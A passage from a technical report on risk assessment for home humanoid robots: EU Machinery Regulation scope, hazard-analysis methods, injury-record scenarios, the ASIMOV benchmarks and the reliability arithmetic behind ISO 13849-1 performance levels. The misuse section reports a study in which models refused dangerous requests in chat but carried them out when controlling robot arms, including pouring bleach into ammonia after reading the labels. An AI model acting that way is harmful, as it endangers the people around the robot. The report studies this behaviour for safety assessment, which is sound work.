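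It is also unclear which robots the rule covers, because the Regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving". Many humanoids run on a model that learned from data before sale and then stays fixed, and the rule could be read either way for them.

The broad reading covers fixed models. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that the evolution took place during training and appears when the machine operates. It expects that most machine-learning components will have to comply, including pre-trained neural networks and models that are "frozen" after training. The argument for this reading is that a robot with a fixed model can still respond to a new instruction in a way its maker never saw. Intertek has a commercial interest in more machines needing assessment, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

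On the narrow reading, a machine is self-evolving only if its behaviour keeps changing after sale. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as two separate properties. The Regulation's wording supports this. Its list of safety components includes those with self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches", and naming both properties would add little if every learned model were self-evolving. Annex III also requires the assessor to consider hazards that may arise during the machine's life as an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which is hard to apply to a model that never changes.

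The narrow reading fits the text better, but it would exempt fewer humanoids than it first appears to. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* points out that a useful home robot must remember the home, its occupants and their preferences. If these memories change what the robot does, its behaviour may be partly self-evolving even though its model is fixed. A robot that updates its model from customers' recordings is a clearer case. A maker who is exempt from the rule must still determine the machine's limits and design it to prevent dangerous abnormal use, since those duties apply to all machinery.

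The Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation that could settle the matter in practice, but the experts drafting it have struggled to agree. In November 2025 the subgroup on AI safety functions had 41 members, and the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group (2025) planned for three drafting teams to each write a text by 12 January 2026. By April 2026 the subgroup's leader had instead written a base proposal because of a "wide variety of positions", according to the Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026).

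IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission's expert group approved four chapters of the Commission's guide on 5 November 2026, and that the Commission had released them as a partial publication by 11 November. The chapter on protection against corruption covers two points of the section on control systems, which deal with outside influences (including malicious attacks) and the logging of software versions. It does not cover the rule on task and movement space. The chapters on AI safety functions and autonomous mobile machines were unfinished on that date.

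Even a finished chapter would not bind anyone, because the guide is "purely supportive and non-binding", according to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). During a discussion of seat belts at the same meeting, member states warned that courts would ultimately follow the legal text.

### Whether a strict envelope defeats the product

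Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute in South Korea, thinks an envelope is the wrong answer for a home humanoid. In an IEEE Spectrum interview, *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (first published 19 May 2026), Lee says that a robot that is safe only in standardised rooms, with healthy adults and under well-defined conditions, "is not really a domestic humanoid at all". People buy a home humanoid to work in places that nobody controls, where children, visitors, pets, clutter and tight spaces are normal. An envelope that excludes these conditions would rule out the use the robot is bought for.

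Lee's second point is that safety depends on the robot and the people together, because a robot changes what people do, and their actions change what it perceives and does next. The assessor should therefore ask which human states the robot will encounter and whether it stays safe across all of them. Someone must also decide whose way of walking counts as normal. Lee argues that older adults, who are often the intended users, are not systematically represented in the groups that write the standard.

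One reply is that an envelope can be wide in some respects and narrow in others. The company can write "anyone" under people and compensate with a lighter body, softer surfaces and less force. 1X seems to have partly done this. Its Neo weighs 30 kg, less than half as much as the average humanoid, and Prather and Keller name 1X as one of only two companies whose robots don't have hard shells. This reply is weaker for the 66 kg humanoid, because changing its documented limits would not make it lighter.

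Robot vacuum cleaners suggest another reply. They work reliably among children, pets and clutter, and *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* attributes this to their fixed task. A robot can therefore work in an uncontrolled home, though this is much harder when its tasks are open too. But this partly supports Lee, since a much cheaper single-purpose machine could do the job of a humanoid limited to one fixed task.

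A company could also start with strict limits and loosen them as evidence accumulates, as regulators did when they raised the speed limit for lane-keeping systems. But a car confined to motorways is already useful, whereas a humanoid confined to tidy homes without children may find few buyers. The company would then be under pressure to loosen the limits to increase sales, before it had much evidence.

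Lee is right that a strict envelope would remove much of what makes a home humanoid attractive. The company therefore can't make the robot safe mainly by excluding the people and conditions that homes normally contain, but it still has a legal duty to determine limits, however wide they have to be.

### Narrow instructions and broad advertising

Written limits also fail when users have no reason or no means to follow them. Doosan Robotics' *Product Usage and Risk Assessment*, part of the manual for an industrial robot arm, gives the arm's purpose as transferring and assembling objects. It lists inappropriate uses, for which the company disclaims responsibility. Some are clear, such as transporting people or animals and working in potentially explosive environments. Another is standing on the robot as a step, which is foreseeable misuse because someone who needs to reach a high shelf may well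 try it.

Other entries are of little use as limits. The manual excludes use "without risk assessment" and use in environments "with insufficient safety functions". A user can't tell whether the safety functions are sufficient until someone has done the assessment. Doosan can write this because it expects an integrator to assess each installation, and the manual includes instructions for doing so. If the manual of a home humanoid had the same two exclusions, a family would have to do a risk assessment that requires an engineer.

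Advertising creates a different problem when it contradicts the instructions. Suppose the company's manual forbids using the humanoid near children, but its sales video shows the robot handing a boy his breakfast. Under the Regulation, intended use depends on the instructions, so serving the boy breakfast is not an intended use. But parents will predictably do what they saw in the video, so the assessor must still include it as foreseeable misuse. The EU's AI Act addresses advertising more directly by including the provider's promotional and sales materials in its definition of an AI system's intended purpose.

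The advertising for real home humanoids is also broad. 1X promises that its robot, Neo, will do household chores, but *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites an assessment by MIT Technology Review that Neo still needs a remote operator for most tasks. The promise may be fair for the robot and operator together, but then the limits must also cover what the operator can see, how many homes one person supervises, and what the robot does if the connection fails while it is holding a pan.

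The head of Figure has spoken of one humanoid doing millions of tasks. The company reports that its robot completed 56% of whole tasks in 30 homes that were new to it. Figure ran this evaluation itself and counted any attempt that needed a safety intervention as a failure. The assessor has to expect that a buyer who has heard only about the millions of tasks will try many that the robot can't finish.

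Before the robot goes on sale, an assessor can compare its written limits with the company's videos and sales pages, and note every person, object and room shown there that falls outside the limits. If there are any, the company has to change the robot, the limits or the advertising.

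## Finding hazards without a task list

Once the company has written down the humanoid's limits, the assessor looks for hazards within them. When assessing a saw, the assessor mostly examines the saw itself. The humanoid also takes on the hazards of whatever it picks up, such as a knife or a kettle, and without a task list the assessor can't tell which objects those will be.

Handing a person a hot drink is a useful test case. The robot's operating envelope for home use excludes hot liquids, but the robot can't always recognise them, and people who want tea will probably ask the robot for it. The assessor therefore has to examine the handover as foreseeable misuse.

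### Three methods applied to a cup of tea

Engineers in the process industries developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the 1970s. They combine a parameter of the plant, such as flow, with a guide word, such as "reverse", and consider what would follow. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) adapts this method to robots by applying the guide words to diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a notation that software engineers use to describe what a system does.

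The assessor starts by modelling the handover. This means writing down what must be true before it (the person is awake, seated and facing the robot), throughout it (the mug stays upright) and after it (the person has the mug by the handle). The assessor also draws the exchanges in order. The robot holds out the mug, the person takes hold, and the robot senses the pull and lets go. Each condition and exchange is then paired with each guide word that fits it, which produces rows like these:

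| Part of the handover | Guide word | Deviation | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot lets go | Early | The person has only touched the mug | Tea falls into the person's lap |
| Robot lets go | No | The robot holds on while the person pulls | Tea slops over the person's hand |
| Person takes hold | Other than | A toddler reaches the mug first | The toddler is scalded |
| Person is awake and seated | As well as | The person also has a baby on their lap | The baby is scalded |

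For each row, the assessor notes possible causes, how severe the harm would be, and what to do about it. For the first row, the robot could let go only when it senses that the person is carrying the mug's weight.

Guiochet reports how much work this took for three robots, including a mobile arm for workshops and factories that could hand objects to people. One analyst modelled nine uses of the arm, considered 1,694 possible deviations, found a meaningful interpretation for 768 of them and identified 21 hazards in less than half a month of work. At that rate, one person could cover four hundred household tasks in under two years. The company could afford that, but it doesn't know which four hundred tasks to model.

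HAZOP-UML therefore still needs a list of uses. The assessor can shorten the list by modelling general interactions, such as "hand over an object", without specifying the object. Applying the guide word "other than" to the object then gives "the robot hands over the wrong object", but the assessor still has to realise that the object could be a knife. Guiochet also points out that the diagrams leave out the surroundings, although the same scenario may go wrong differently in poor light.

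System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, starts from the harm to be prevented and the commands that control the machine. Here the harm is a scald. The assessor draws the control loop, in which the user instructs the model, the model commands the arm and hand, and cameras and force sensors report back. The assessor then considers four ways in which each command could be unsafe. For the command to open the hand, they are:

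- The robot doesn't open its hand when it should, and the person wrenches the mug free.
- The robot opens its hand when it shouldn't, for instance when only a toddler has hold of the mug.
- The robot opens its hand too early, too late or in the wrong order, such as before it has warned that the drink is hot.
- The robot stops too soon or carries on too long. This applies to commands that take time, so the assessor would consider it for lowering the mug rather than for opening the hand.

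The last step is to work out why the robot might do any of this. For example, the person's sleeve may hide the handle from the camera, so the model wrongly classifies the person as holding it.

An assessor using STPA doesn't need a list of uses, because opening the hand is the same command whether the robot is serving tea or sorting laundry, and the robot's body allows only a limited number of such commands. The assessor does need a list of circumstances, since opening the hand is harmless over a laundry basket but dangerous over someone's lap. Vision-language-action models make this harder because they output a stream of small movements rather than a command called "open the hand", so the assessor has to decide how to group the movements.

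Guiochet objects that STPA doesn't model scenarios and that it represents users as "controllers", which is unclear when people and robots interact. The objection is fair in the tea example, because a grandmother who dozes off with her hand out isn't controlling anything. An assessor who thinks of her only as the source of instructions could easily miss her.

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken. A camera may work as designed and still fail to detect a glass mug against a bright window. The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. An alert adult taking a mug at a table is a known scenario that should be safe, and the developer confirms this with tests. The glass mug against the window is known and hazardous, so the developer has to improve the design or restrict the use.

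The hardest scenarios are the hazardous ones nobody has thought of yet. The developer looks for them by running varied trials and simulations, and by watching what happens after sale. A trial with older people might show that the robot mistakes a hand tremor for a firm pull and lets go of the mug. Once that scenario is known, the developer can fix the fault. The developer keeps searching until the evidence suggests that the remaining unknown hazards are rare enough to meet a target set in advance.

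A robot maker could use this method without a list of tasks, but would still need a description of what the robot is meant to do and under what conditions, to know where to run the trials. For the humanoid, that description is the operating envelope. The trials would have to vary the people and objects, which the home envelope describes least well.

The methods work best together. STPA identifies the commands that can hurt someone, HAZOP-UML suits the few interactions that are certain to be common, and ISO 21448-style trials reveal circumstances that the assessor didn't imagine. However, the assessor needs realistic circumstances to put into all three.

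### Scenarios from injury records

Hospital records can help identify hazards because they show how people get hurt at home, regardless of what a robot is meant to do there. The US National Electronic Injury Surveillance System collects around 500,000 reports a year from the emergency departments of about 100 hospitals. Each report includes a short narrative, a diagnosis and details such as the patient's age.

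The assessor first selects injury records by type of injury, since a random sample would contain many common injuries and few rare ones. The assessor then reduces each narrative to a person, an object and a place, and adds the robot to the scene, either as a bystander or in place of whoever made the mistake. Finally, the assessor considers which of the robot's actions would cause the injury or make it worse.

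Suppose a record describes a two-year-old who pulled a cup of tea off a low table. If we add the humanoid to the scene, the hazard is that the robot puts a mug down within a child's reach. A HAZOP-UML study of the handover would probably have missed this, because the robot doesn't hand the mug to anyone.

The records describe accidents that happened without humanoids, so they are unlikely to include a 66 kg machine falling on a toddler, or fingers caught in its elbow. They also provide little evidence of how often a robot would cause each injury. A robot doesn't get tired or distracted as a parent does, but it may misjudge the edge of a table in a way that no parent would. The assessor should use the records to identify kinds of hazard, and other evidence to estimate how probable they are.

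### The ASIMOV benchmarks

Google DeepMind has used the same hospital records to test whether AI models recognise danger. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, created the first ASIMOV benchmark from injury reports and images of real scenes. It contains 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions, mostly for training. Only 304 situations from injury reports are reserved for validation, according to the catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. The best result was 84.3% agreement with human judgements, by a model using machine-written rules of behaviour.

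The second version came out in September 2025 with *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025). One AI model wrote scenarios from the hospital records and, for one part of the test, from typical physical limits of robots. Another model criticised the drafts. Image and video generators illustrated some of the scenarios, and people supplied the correct answers. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the robot could tell her. The model being tested has to name the most likely injury and its severity, and judge whether telling the grandmother would reduce the risk.

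The researchers tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, along with smaller models from the same three companies.

| Part of ASIMOV-2.0 | Scenarios | What the model has to do | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 319 in text | Name the injury and its severity; judge a proposed action | The three large models averaged 92.3% on the kind of injury and 88.7% on whether it was severe. Top models scored 74% on the action's effect and 66% on the severity after it |
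| Video | 287 generated clips of 5 to 10 seconds | Recognise danger; give the last moment at which a robot could prevent the injury | Gemini 2.5 Pro was within half a second of the human answer in 56% of clips |
| Constraints | 164 images | Point only to objects that the robot's stated limits allow it to handle | Models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The models were better at recognising a dangerous situation than at predicting how an action would change it, and a robot has to do both. Accuracy at recognising risks was 27% lower in videos than in text for Claude Opus 4.1, and 40% lower for GPT-5. Smaller models mostly did worse than large ones, but their speed makes them the natural choice for running on the robot itself.

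Gemini 2.5 Pro misjudged the last moment to intervene by 0.75 seconds on average. That is a long time in a kitchen, where a mug dropped from 1 m hits the floor in about 0.45 seconds.

Some of these weaknesses may be easy to reduce. When Jindal and colleagues trained one of Google's robotics models on 200 more examples of physical limits, it broke the limits less often than any of the major models. The scores are more than a year old, and current models probably do better.

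Five people rated each scenario, and the researchers removed those on which the raters disagreed, which makes the test easier than a real home. A benchmark needs clear answers, but an assessor should keep the disputed scenarios, because a robot will also meet situations in which reasonable people disagree about whether something is dangerous.

Parada (2026) announced the newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, on 30 July 2026 in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model that plans a robot's work and passes each step to a vision-language-action model. The planner has to refuse unsafe steps, predict whether a task is possible and ask a person for help when it is uncertain. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, the test includes limits on payload and reach, and decisions about whether to stop or continue.

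*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's new planning model follows safety instructions and detects nearby people better than its predecessor and other leading models. Neither Parada's announcement nor the model card (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026) gives an ASIMOV-Agentic score, and both refer readers to a separate safety report. The model card also tells users not to use the company's robotics models where a malfunction "could reasonably foreseeably lead to death, personal injury, or property damage". Read literally, this would rule out carrying hot tea around a living room, since a spill could scald someone.

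The company can use the ASIMOV scenarios as a checklist of hazards for its assessor and as a test for its own model. Because the test consists of questions and answers, it reveals little about how the robot moves. A model may correctly answer that hot coffee is dangerous for a child, and the arm may still jerk and spill it. The situation also doesn't change while the model works out its answer. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, notes that in a real system a single action can immediately change the risk. Stopping suddenly is the safe choice for a robot with empty hands, but if the robot is walking with a full mug of hot tea, it may throw the tea over someone.

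### Misuse through spoken instructions

In the box-stacking cell, the foreseeable misuse was climbing through an opening. A person at home can misuse a humanoid from across the room by asking it to do something dangerous, often without realising the danger.

Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, tested seven recent models on five dangerous requests. One was to stab "the thing that's not the bread", which was a baby doll. The others sounded more ordinary, such as "put the can on the burner", where the can held compressed air. In text, where the user named the objects, the models refused 73% of the requests. When the same models controlled a simulated two-armed robot, they refused between 18% and 25%, depending on how they controlled it. On a real robot, six models that commanded the position of its grippers refused in 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol, which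 had refused every request in text, refused none on the real robot.

Perception errors explain only part of this. When the researchers told the models what the objects were and asked for a plan in text, the models refused to put the can on the burner in 51 of 70 samples. When the models had the same information but controlled the simulated gripper, they never refused. In the real trials with bleach and ammonia, Claude Fable 5.1 read both labels in 21 of 22 attempts and still tried to pour the two together in 18 of those 21.

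Only 12 of the 214 refusals on the real robot came after it had started the task. If models mostly check for danger at the beginning, a home robot may not react when a toddler walks up halfway through a handover.

The study's percentages show that an assessor can't accept a model's refusals in a chat window as evidence that a robot using the model will refuse. They don't predict how a particular home robot would behave, because the study used one wording for each request and few trials for each combination of model and task. A finished product might also have filters that block dangerous plans.

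Ambiguous requests are harder to assess, because the robot should carry them out but can do so in a dangerous way. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine a care-home resident who asks for a "nice and toasty" bath. The resident hasn't given a temperature, and water that feels pleasant to one person can scald another. The robot could ask, but if it asks about everything, people will get irritated and start answering without thinking. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends that tests of home robots report how many clarifying questions the robot asks and how it handles corrections and interruptions.

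The guide words of HAZOP-UML can help identify possible failures here if the assessor treats the spoken request as one of the exchanges. Take the request "give Grandma her tea when it's cooled down". With "part of", the robot misses the last four words and serves the tea at once. With "other than", the speaker is a child or a character on television. With "late", the robot hears "stop" only after it has let go of the mug. The assessor can work through a few dozen typical requests this way without knowing every task.

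Children need special attention because voice control can't be kept out of their reach. A parent can lock away a saw, but a four-year-old can ask the humanoid for Daddy's coffee from across the room. The usual safety tests are a poor guide to the risks this creates. Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, tested robots in parks, a pedestrian underpass and a library. They point out that industrial tests assume healthy working adults who have learned about the risks, and consider harm to only one person at a time. The standard for driverless factory trucks, for example, represents people by two cylinders, one for a person standing and one for a person lying down, neither of which resembles a child sitting on the kitchen floor.

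Overtrust develops more slowly. After a hundred cups of tea without an accident, a user may hold out a hand without looking up from a book, or ask the robot to keep an eye on the baby. The robot may deserve some of this trust but still not be safe enough for these uses. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. The assessor should therefore include users who have stopped watching, even if everyone in the first trials paid close attention. The assessor should also expect some people to deliberately try to get round the robot's safeguards.

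### Judging when the search has gone far enough

No method finds every hazard, as Guiochet acknowledges, so the assessor has to decide when to stop. One check is to have someone else search again by a different method. For a robot that helps patients to stand and walk, a workshop of safety and robotics experts had identified six of the 16 hazards on the final HAZOP-UML list. The workshop missed, for example, the hazard of the robot getting in the way of medical staff, which could matter a great deal in an emergency. If a second search finds that many new hazards, it is too early to stop.

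Once people are using the robot in trials, the company can also measure how often they ask for something new. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised the estimate for this, and Good published it in 1953. The company sorts all the requests so far into kinds and counts the kinds that have occurred exactly once. It then divides that number by the total number of requests:

share of coming requests that are of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ all requests seen

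Suppose people in the trial homes have made 2,000 requests, and 240 kinds of request have occurred only once. Then 240 ÷ 2,000 = 0.12, so about 12% of future requests will be of a kind the company has never seen. In a home where people make 50 requests a day, that is about six a day.

The method works because the next request should behave much like the 2,000 already received. Any one of those, had it arrived last, would have been new to the company only if no other request was of its kind. That is true of 240 of them, so the chance that the next request will be of a new kind should be about 12%.

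The estimate assumes that future use resembles past use. This assumption fails if the trial homes belonged to the company's engineers and the customers have small children. It also fails when a baby learns to crawl, when an update teaches the robot to cook, or when people come to trust the robot and ask for riskier things. The company can test the assumption by making the estimate from the first 1,000 requests and comparing it with the share of new kinds of request among the next hundred or so. It should also calculate a separate figure for each type of household, because a low average can hide a high figure for families with toddlers.

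The result also depends on what counts as a kind of request. If "bring me something" is one kind, the company will soon have seen nearly every kind, but it will have grouped bringing a cushion with bringing a kettle. Two requests should count as the same kind only if they involve the same hazards, so handing tea to an adult at a table is a different kind from handing it to someone lying in bed.

Not every new request is dangerous, so the assessor can make a second calculation using only hazardous kinds. If ten of the 240 were hazardous, the estimate would be 10 ÷ 2,000, or 0.5% of requests. A home that makes 50 requests a day would then produce a hazardous request of a new kind about once every four days. At first, 1,000 homes would produce about 250 a day, although some would be duplicates and the number would fall as the company learned of them. Whether the company can sell the robot at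 that point depends on how much harm those requests could cause, which the count doesn't measure.

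## Estimating risk and testing reliability when the use is unknown

After finding the hazards, the assessor estimates how severe and how probable each injury would be. If a safety function will control the hazard, the assessor must also decide how reliable that function has to be. The function that keeps the 66 kg humanoid from falling over is a good test of this step, because it does the same job whether the robot is carrying boxes or folding towels. But the reliability it needs still depends on where the robot is used.

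### The risk graph of ISO 13849-1

ISO 13849-1 is the standard for the parts of a machine's control system that carry out safety functions. Its risk graph leads the assessor through three yes-or-no judgements to one of the performance levels, from a to e. Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019), in *Functional safety of machine controls*, explain how to make the judgements:

- An injury is slight if it normally heals and serious if it normally doesn't, or if it kills.
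- Exposure is frequent if people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes, or long if they spend more than a twentieth of the machine's operating time there. It makes no difference whether this is one person or several.
- Escape is either possible under specific conditions or scarcely possible. The assessor may count only physical means of escape, such as room to step back, because the control system that would slow the machine down may be the part that has failed.

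| Exposure | Escape | Level for a slight injury | Level for a serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and short | Possible | a | c |
| Rare and short | Scarcely possible | b | d |
| Frequent or long | Possible | b | d |
| Frequent or long | Scarcely possible | c | e |

The assessor scores the hazard as if the safety function did not exist. The assessor may then lower the required level by one if reliability data or the accident history of comparable machines indicate that the dangerous event is improbable. Hauke and colleagues illustrate the limits of this reduction with a guillotine for cutting stacks of paper. Accidents on these guillotines are rare, but the machines already have level e safety functions, so their record gives no reason to think that level d would work as well. The maker of a new humanoid has no long accident record to cite, so it should not expect the reduction.

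Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. The last column below applies the upper limit of each range to a fleet of 1,000 robots, each working 16 hours a day.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failures per year in the fleet, at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 584 |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 58 |
| c | 1 to 3 in a million | 18 |
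| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 6 |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0.6 |

Not every failure injures someone, since the robot may fall in an empty room. A low failure rate alone is not enough to reach a level, because the maker must also take measures against software errors and other design mistakes that component failure rates don't capture.

### How badly a fall could hurt someone

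The first judgement is about severity. When the humanoid falls flat, its centre of mass drops by about 0.8 m. The energy this releases is the robot's mass times the acceleration due to gravity times the drop:

66 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.8 m ≈ 520 joules

A 15 kg box would have to fall 3.5 m to release as much. The same robot walking at 0.5 m/s, the speed limit in its home envelope, has only about 8 joules of kinetic energy.

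The EU's drone rules allow a rough comparison. A drone in class C1 must either weigh less than 900 g or transmit less than 80 joules to a person's head if it hits them at its terminal velocity. The robot's fall releases 520 joules, more than six times that limit, though the floor and the robot's own frame would absorb much of the energy. If a sixth of it went into someone's head, it would still exceed the drone limit, which regulators did not set with toddlers in mind.

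The severity of an injury depends on the stopping distance as well as the energy. The average force is the energy divided by the distance over which the moving part comes to a stop, so 50 joules produce an average of 10,000 newtons over 5 mm and 1,000 newtons over 5 cm. A hard shell can therefore do much more damage than a soft one at the same energy. ISO 10218 now includes limits on contact force and pressure for robot arms. However, its first part excludes consumer products for the home and service robots that deal with the public (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026, *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*). A robot can also injure someone after the impact if its full weight rests on them.

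A company can measure impacts on a test rig before it knows any of the robot's tasks. Such measurements are at issue in a lawsuit against Figure AI, an American maker of humanoid robots. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, filed the complaint on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Gruendel alleges that the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives, and that it had dismissed several of his proposals to reduce risk because it wanted to reach the market quickly.

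According to the complaint, as reported by Robotics and Automation News (2025), internal impact tests on the F.02 model produced forces more than double those needed to break an adult skull. The complaint also describes a malfunctioning robot that cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Robotics and Automation News gives the depth as three quarters of an inch, while VnExpress' *Engineer says he was fired after warning Figure AI* gives it as a quarter of an inch. VnExpress adds that Gruendel had presented a safety plan to two potential investors, and that he says the company "gutted" the plan in the month its funding round closed.

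Figure says that it dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and that it will discredit the allegations in court. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026), no trial had tested any of the claims by early December 2026. Until one does, the lawsuit is weak evidence about how hard Figure's robots hit. It also concerns an older model than the Figure 03, which Figure now builds. If the account of the tests is right, an assessor would have to score a blow to the head from the older robot as serious, even if the robot never fell over.

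The assessor should score the 66 kg humanoid's fall as serious in both settings, because a warehouse worker's safety shoes protect the toes but not the head.

### From level c in a warehouse to level e in a home

Suppose workers enter the humanoid's warehouse aisle a few times per shift and spend less than 48 minutes there in a 16-hour day, which is a twentieth of the operating time. Their exposure is rare and short. Whether the workers can escape depends on how fast the robot falls. A rigid rod of the robot's height, starting at rest from a lean of 5°, takes about 1.2 seconds to reach the floor. A trained adult who is facing the robot and has room to step back could get clear. Serious injury, rare exposure and possible escape give level c.

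At home, a toddler may play around the robot's feet for hours and won't step aside when the robot starts to tip. Level e applies because the injury could be serious, exposure is frequent and escape is scarcely possible. The highest permissible failure rate for the same robot therefore falls by a factor of 30, from three in a million per hour to one in ten million per hour.

Universal Robots reached level c for controlled settings with different ratings, treating the injury as slight, exposure as frequent and escape as unlikely. If the assessor keeps those exposure and escape ratings but rates the fall of a 66 kg machine as serious, the warehouse needs level e as well. The company can claim level c only if it keeps people out of the aisle most of the time and leaves them room to escape, so the warehouse envelope should include these conditions.

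The company could also underestimate exposure by averaging across all its customers, a mistake that is hard to spot. Hauke and colleagues recommend using an average value for how long people are exposed. If one home in ten has a toddler who spends a fifth of the robot's operating time beside it, the average across all homes is 2%. That is below the 5% threshold, so toddlers' exposure would count as short, and the requirement would drop to level d. But in homes with a toddler, the figure is 20%. The company should therefore average over time within each type of household.

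Level e is especially demanding for a machine that has to balance. When the fenced palletizing arm detects a fault, it can cut the power and stop. A humanoid that cuts the power to its legs falls over. Hauke and colleagues leave motors out of the reliability calculation if a machine is harmless without power, but the calculation for a walking robot would have to include them. The motors' failure rates add up. If the robot has six motors in each leg and the loss of any one makes it fall, each motor may fail dangerously no more than about 8 times in a billion hours, assuming that the sensors, computer and battery never fail. A design that can stay upright after losing a motor could meet level e more easily, which is why Universal Robots names redundancy as a requirement for that level. The company considers even level c "far from trivial" and says that few humanoid makers, if any, make credible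 claims about stability.

### Which use should set the requirement

When the company doesn't know whether a given robot will work in an aisle or among toddlers, it can design for the worst use, weight each use by its expected frequency, or set a separate requirement for each operating envelope.

Designing for the worst use has a precedent in ordinary machinery. Hauke and colleagues describe a large machine with 20 emergency-stop buttons and 50 motors. Nobody can predict where a person in danger will be standing, so the designer calculates the reliability of the emergency stop for the least favourable place. For the humanoid, this approach means level e everywhere. Warehouse customers would pay for reliability that they may not need, and duplicated motors could make the robot heavier, so it would do more damage if it still fell. The worst use is also only clearly defined within stated limits.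 The designer of the large machine can check every place where a person might stand, but the humanoid's worst use might be one that nobody has assessed, such as carrying a baby downstairs.

Weighting by expected use is cheaper, and an insurer might price the risk this way. Suppose a fall injures someone once in 1,000 times in a warehouse and once in 20 times in a home with a toddler. If the fleet spends 90% of its hours in warehouses and 10% in such homes, about one fall in 170 causes an injury. That average is correct for the fleet, but a fall in one of the homes is more than eight times as likely as the average fall to injure someone. If home sales grow until the hours are evenly split, the average rises to about one in 39, and a company that based its requirement on the first average would have to revise it. The risk graph also doesn't include such weights, because it is used to assess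 the risk to people near a particular machine.

Separate requirements avoid both problems, as long as each robot stays in its envelope. The company could build a warehouse model to level c and a home model to level e, but it would need two designs, two sets of tests and smaller production runs. If it sells one body for both markets, that body has to meet level e, and the saving from level c disappears. The warehouse model would also need something that stops it from working in a home, such as a check that it is inside a mapped site before it stands up. That check would need to meet level e, because if it failed, a level c robot could be walking near a toddler. Separate models are probably still the better choice, because a position check is much simpler than a pair of legs.

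The humanoid's maker should therefore assess the risks in warehouses and homes separately, assuming the worst use in each. At home, that includes use around a toddler from the first day.

### What failure-free hours can prove

The company then has to show that the robot meets the level. Makers of ordinary machines mostly show this by calculating from component failure rates, the amount of redundancy and how many faults the machine's self-checks will catch. No table of component data lists how often a vision-language-action model will misjudge a step, so if balance depends partly on such a model, the company will want to test the whole robot.

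Suppose the robot has a constant rate of λ dangerous failures per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). If the rate were so high that this probability was only 5%, a clean test would be surprising, so a clean test rules out rates above that value with 95% confidence:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

The company needs about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure to show that the rate is below one in a million per hour. A fleet of 1,000 robots working 16 hours a day would take about 188 days to reach that total. Showing that the rate is below the upper limit of level e requires 30 million hours, which would take the same fleet more than five years.

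These times apply only if the robot has no failures during the test. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n, so the test for one in a million would take almost 300 days. If the company changes the software to fix the fault, the earlier hours were run on a slightly different robot, and the company has to argue that they still count. Frequent updates make a five-year test close to meaningless. Testing in real homes also exposes toddlers to the robot before the company knows whether that is safe.

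The company can test for fewer hours if it makes the test harder, for example by pushing the robot or putting toys under its feet far more often than would happen in ordinary use. It then has to know how much harder the test is, which again requires knowing what ordinary use is.

The bound applies only to use in conditions like those of the test. Three million failure-free hours in level, well-lit aisles provide very little evidence about how a robot will handle rugs and stairs. A thousand robots with the same software may also share a weakness that can go undetected until they meet the condition that triggers it.

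### When the mix of tasks changes

A test result can go out of date without any change to the robot. Suppose the humanoid fails at 0.1% of easy tasks, such as carrying towels, and at 2% of tasks with hot liquids. In the test homes, 95% of tasks are easy and 5% involve hot liquids:

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.195%

The robot then goes to a household that drinks a lot of tea, where the mix is 60/40:

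0.60 × 0.1% + 0.40 × 2% = 0.86%

The failure rate is more than four times as high, and the extra failures are the ones that scald people. If a company had published only the 0.195% figure, the second household would have badly underestimated its risk.

The company can avoid this by reporting a failure rate for each kind of task, so that anyone can recalculate the total for their own mix. This needs a larger or differently designed test, because only 500 of the 10,000 tasks in the original mix involve hot liquids. If ten of those fail, the true failure rate for hot liquids could reasonably be from about 1% to 3.7%, and the total for the tea-drinking household from about 0.4% to 1.5%. It would be better to test hot liquids several thousand times and towels less often, even though no household has that mix of tasks.

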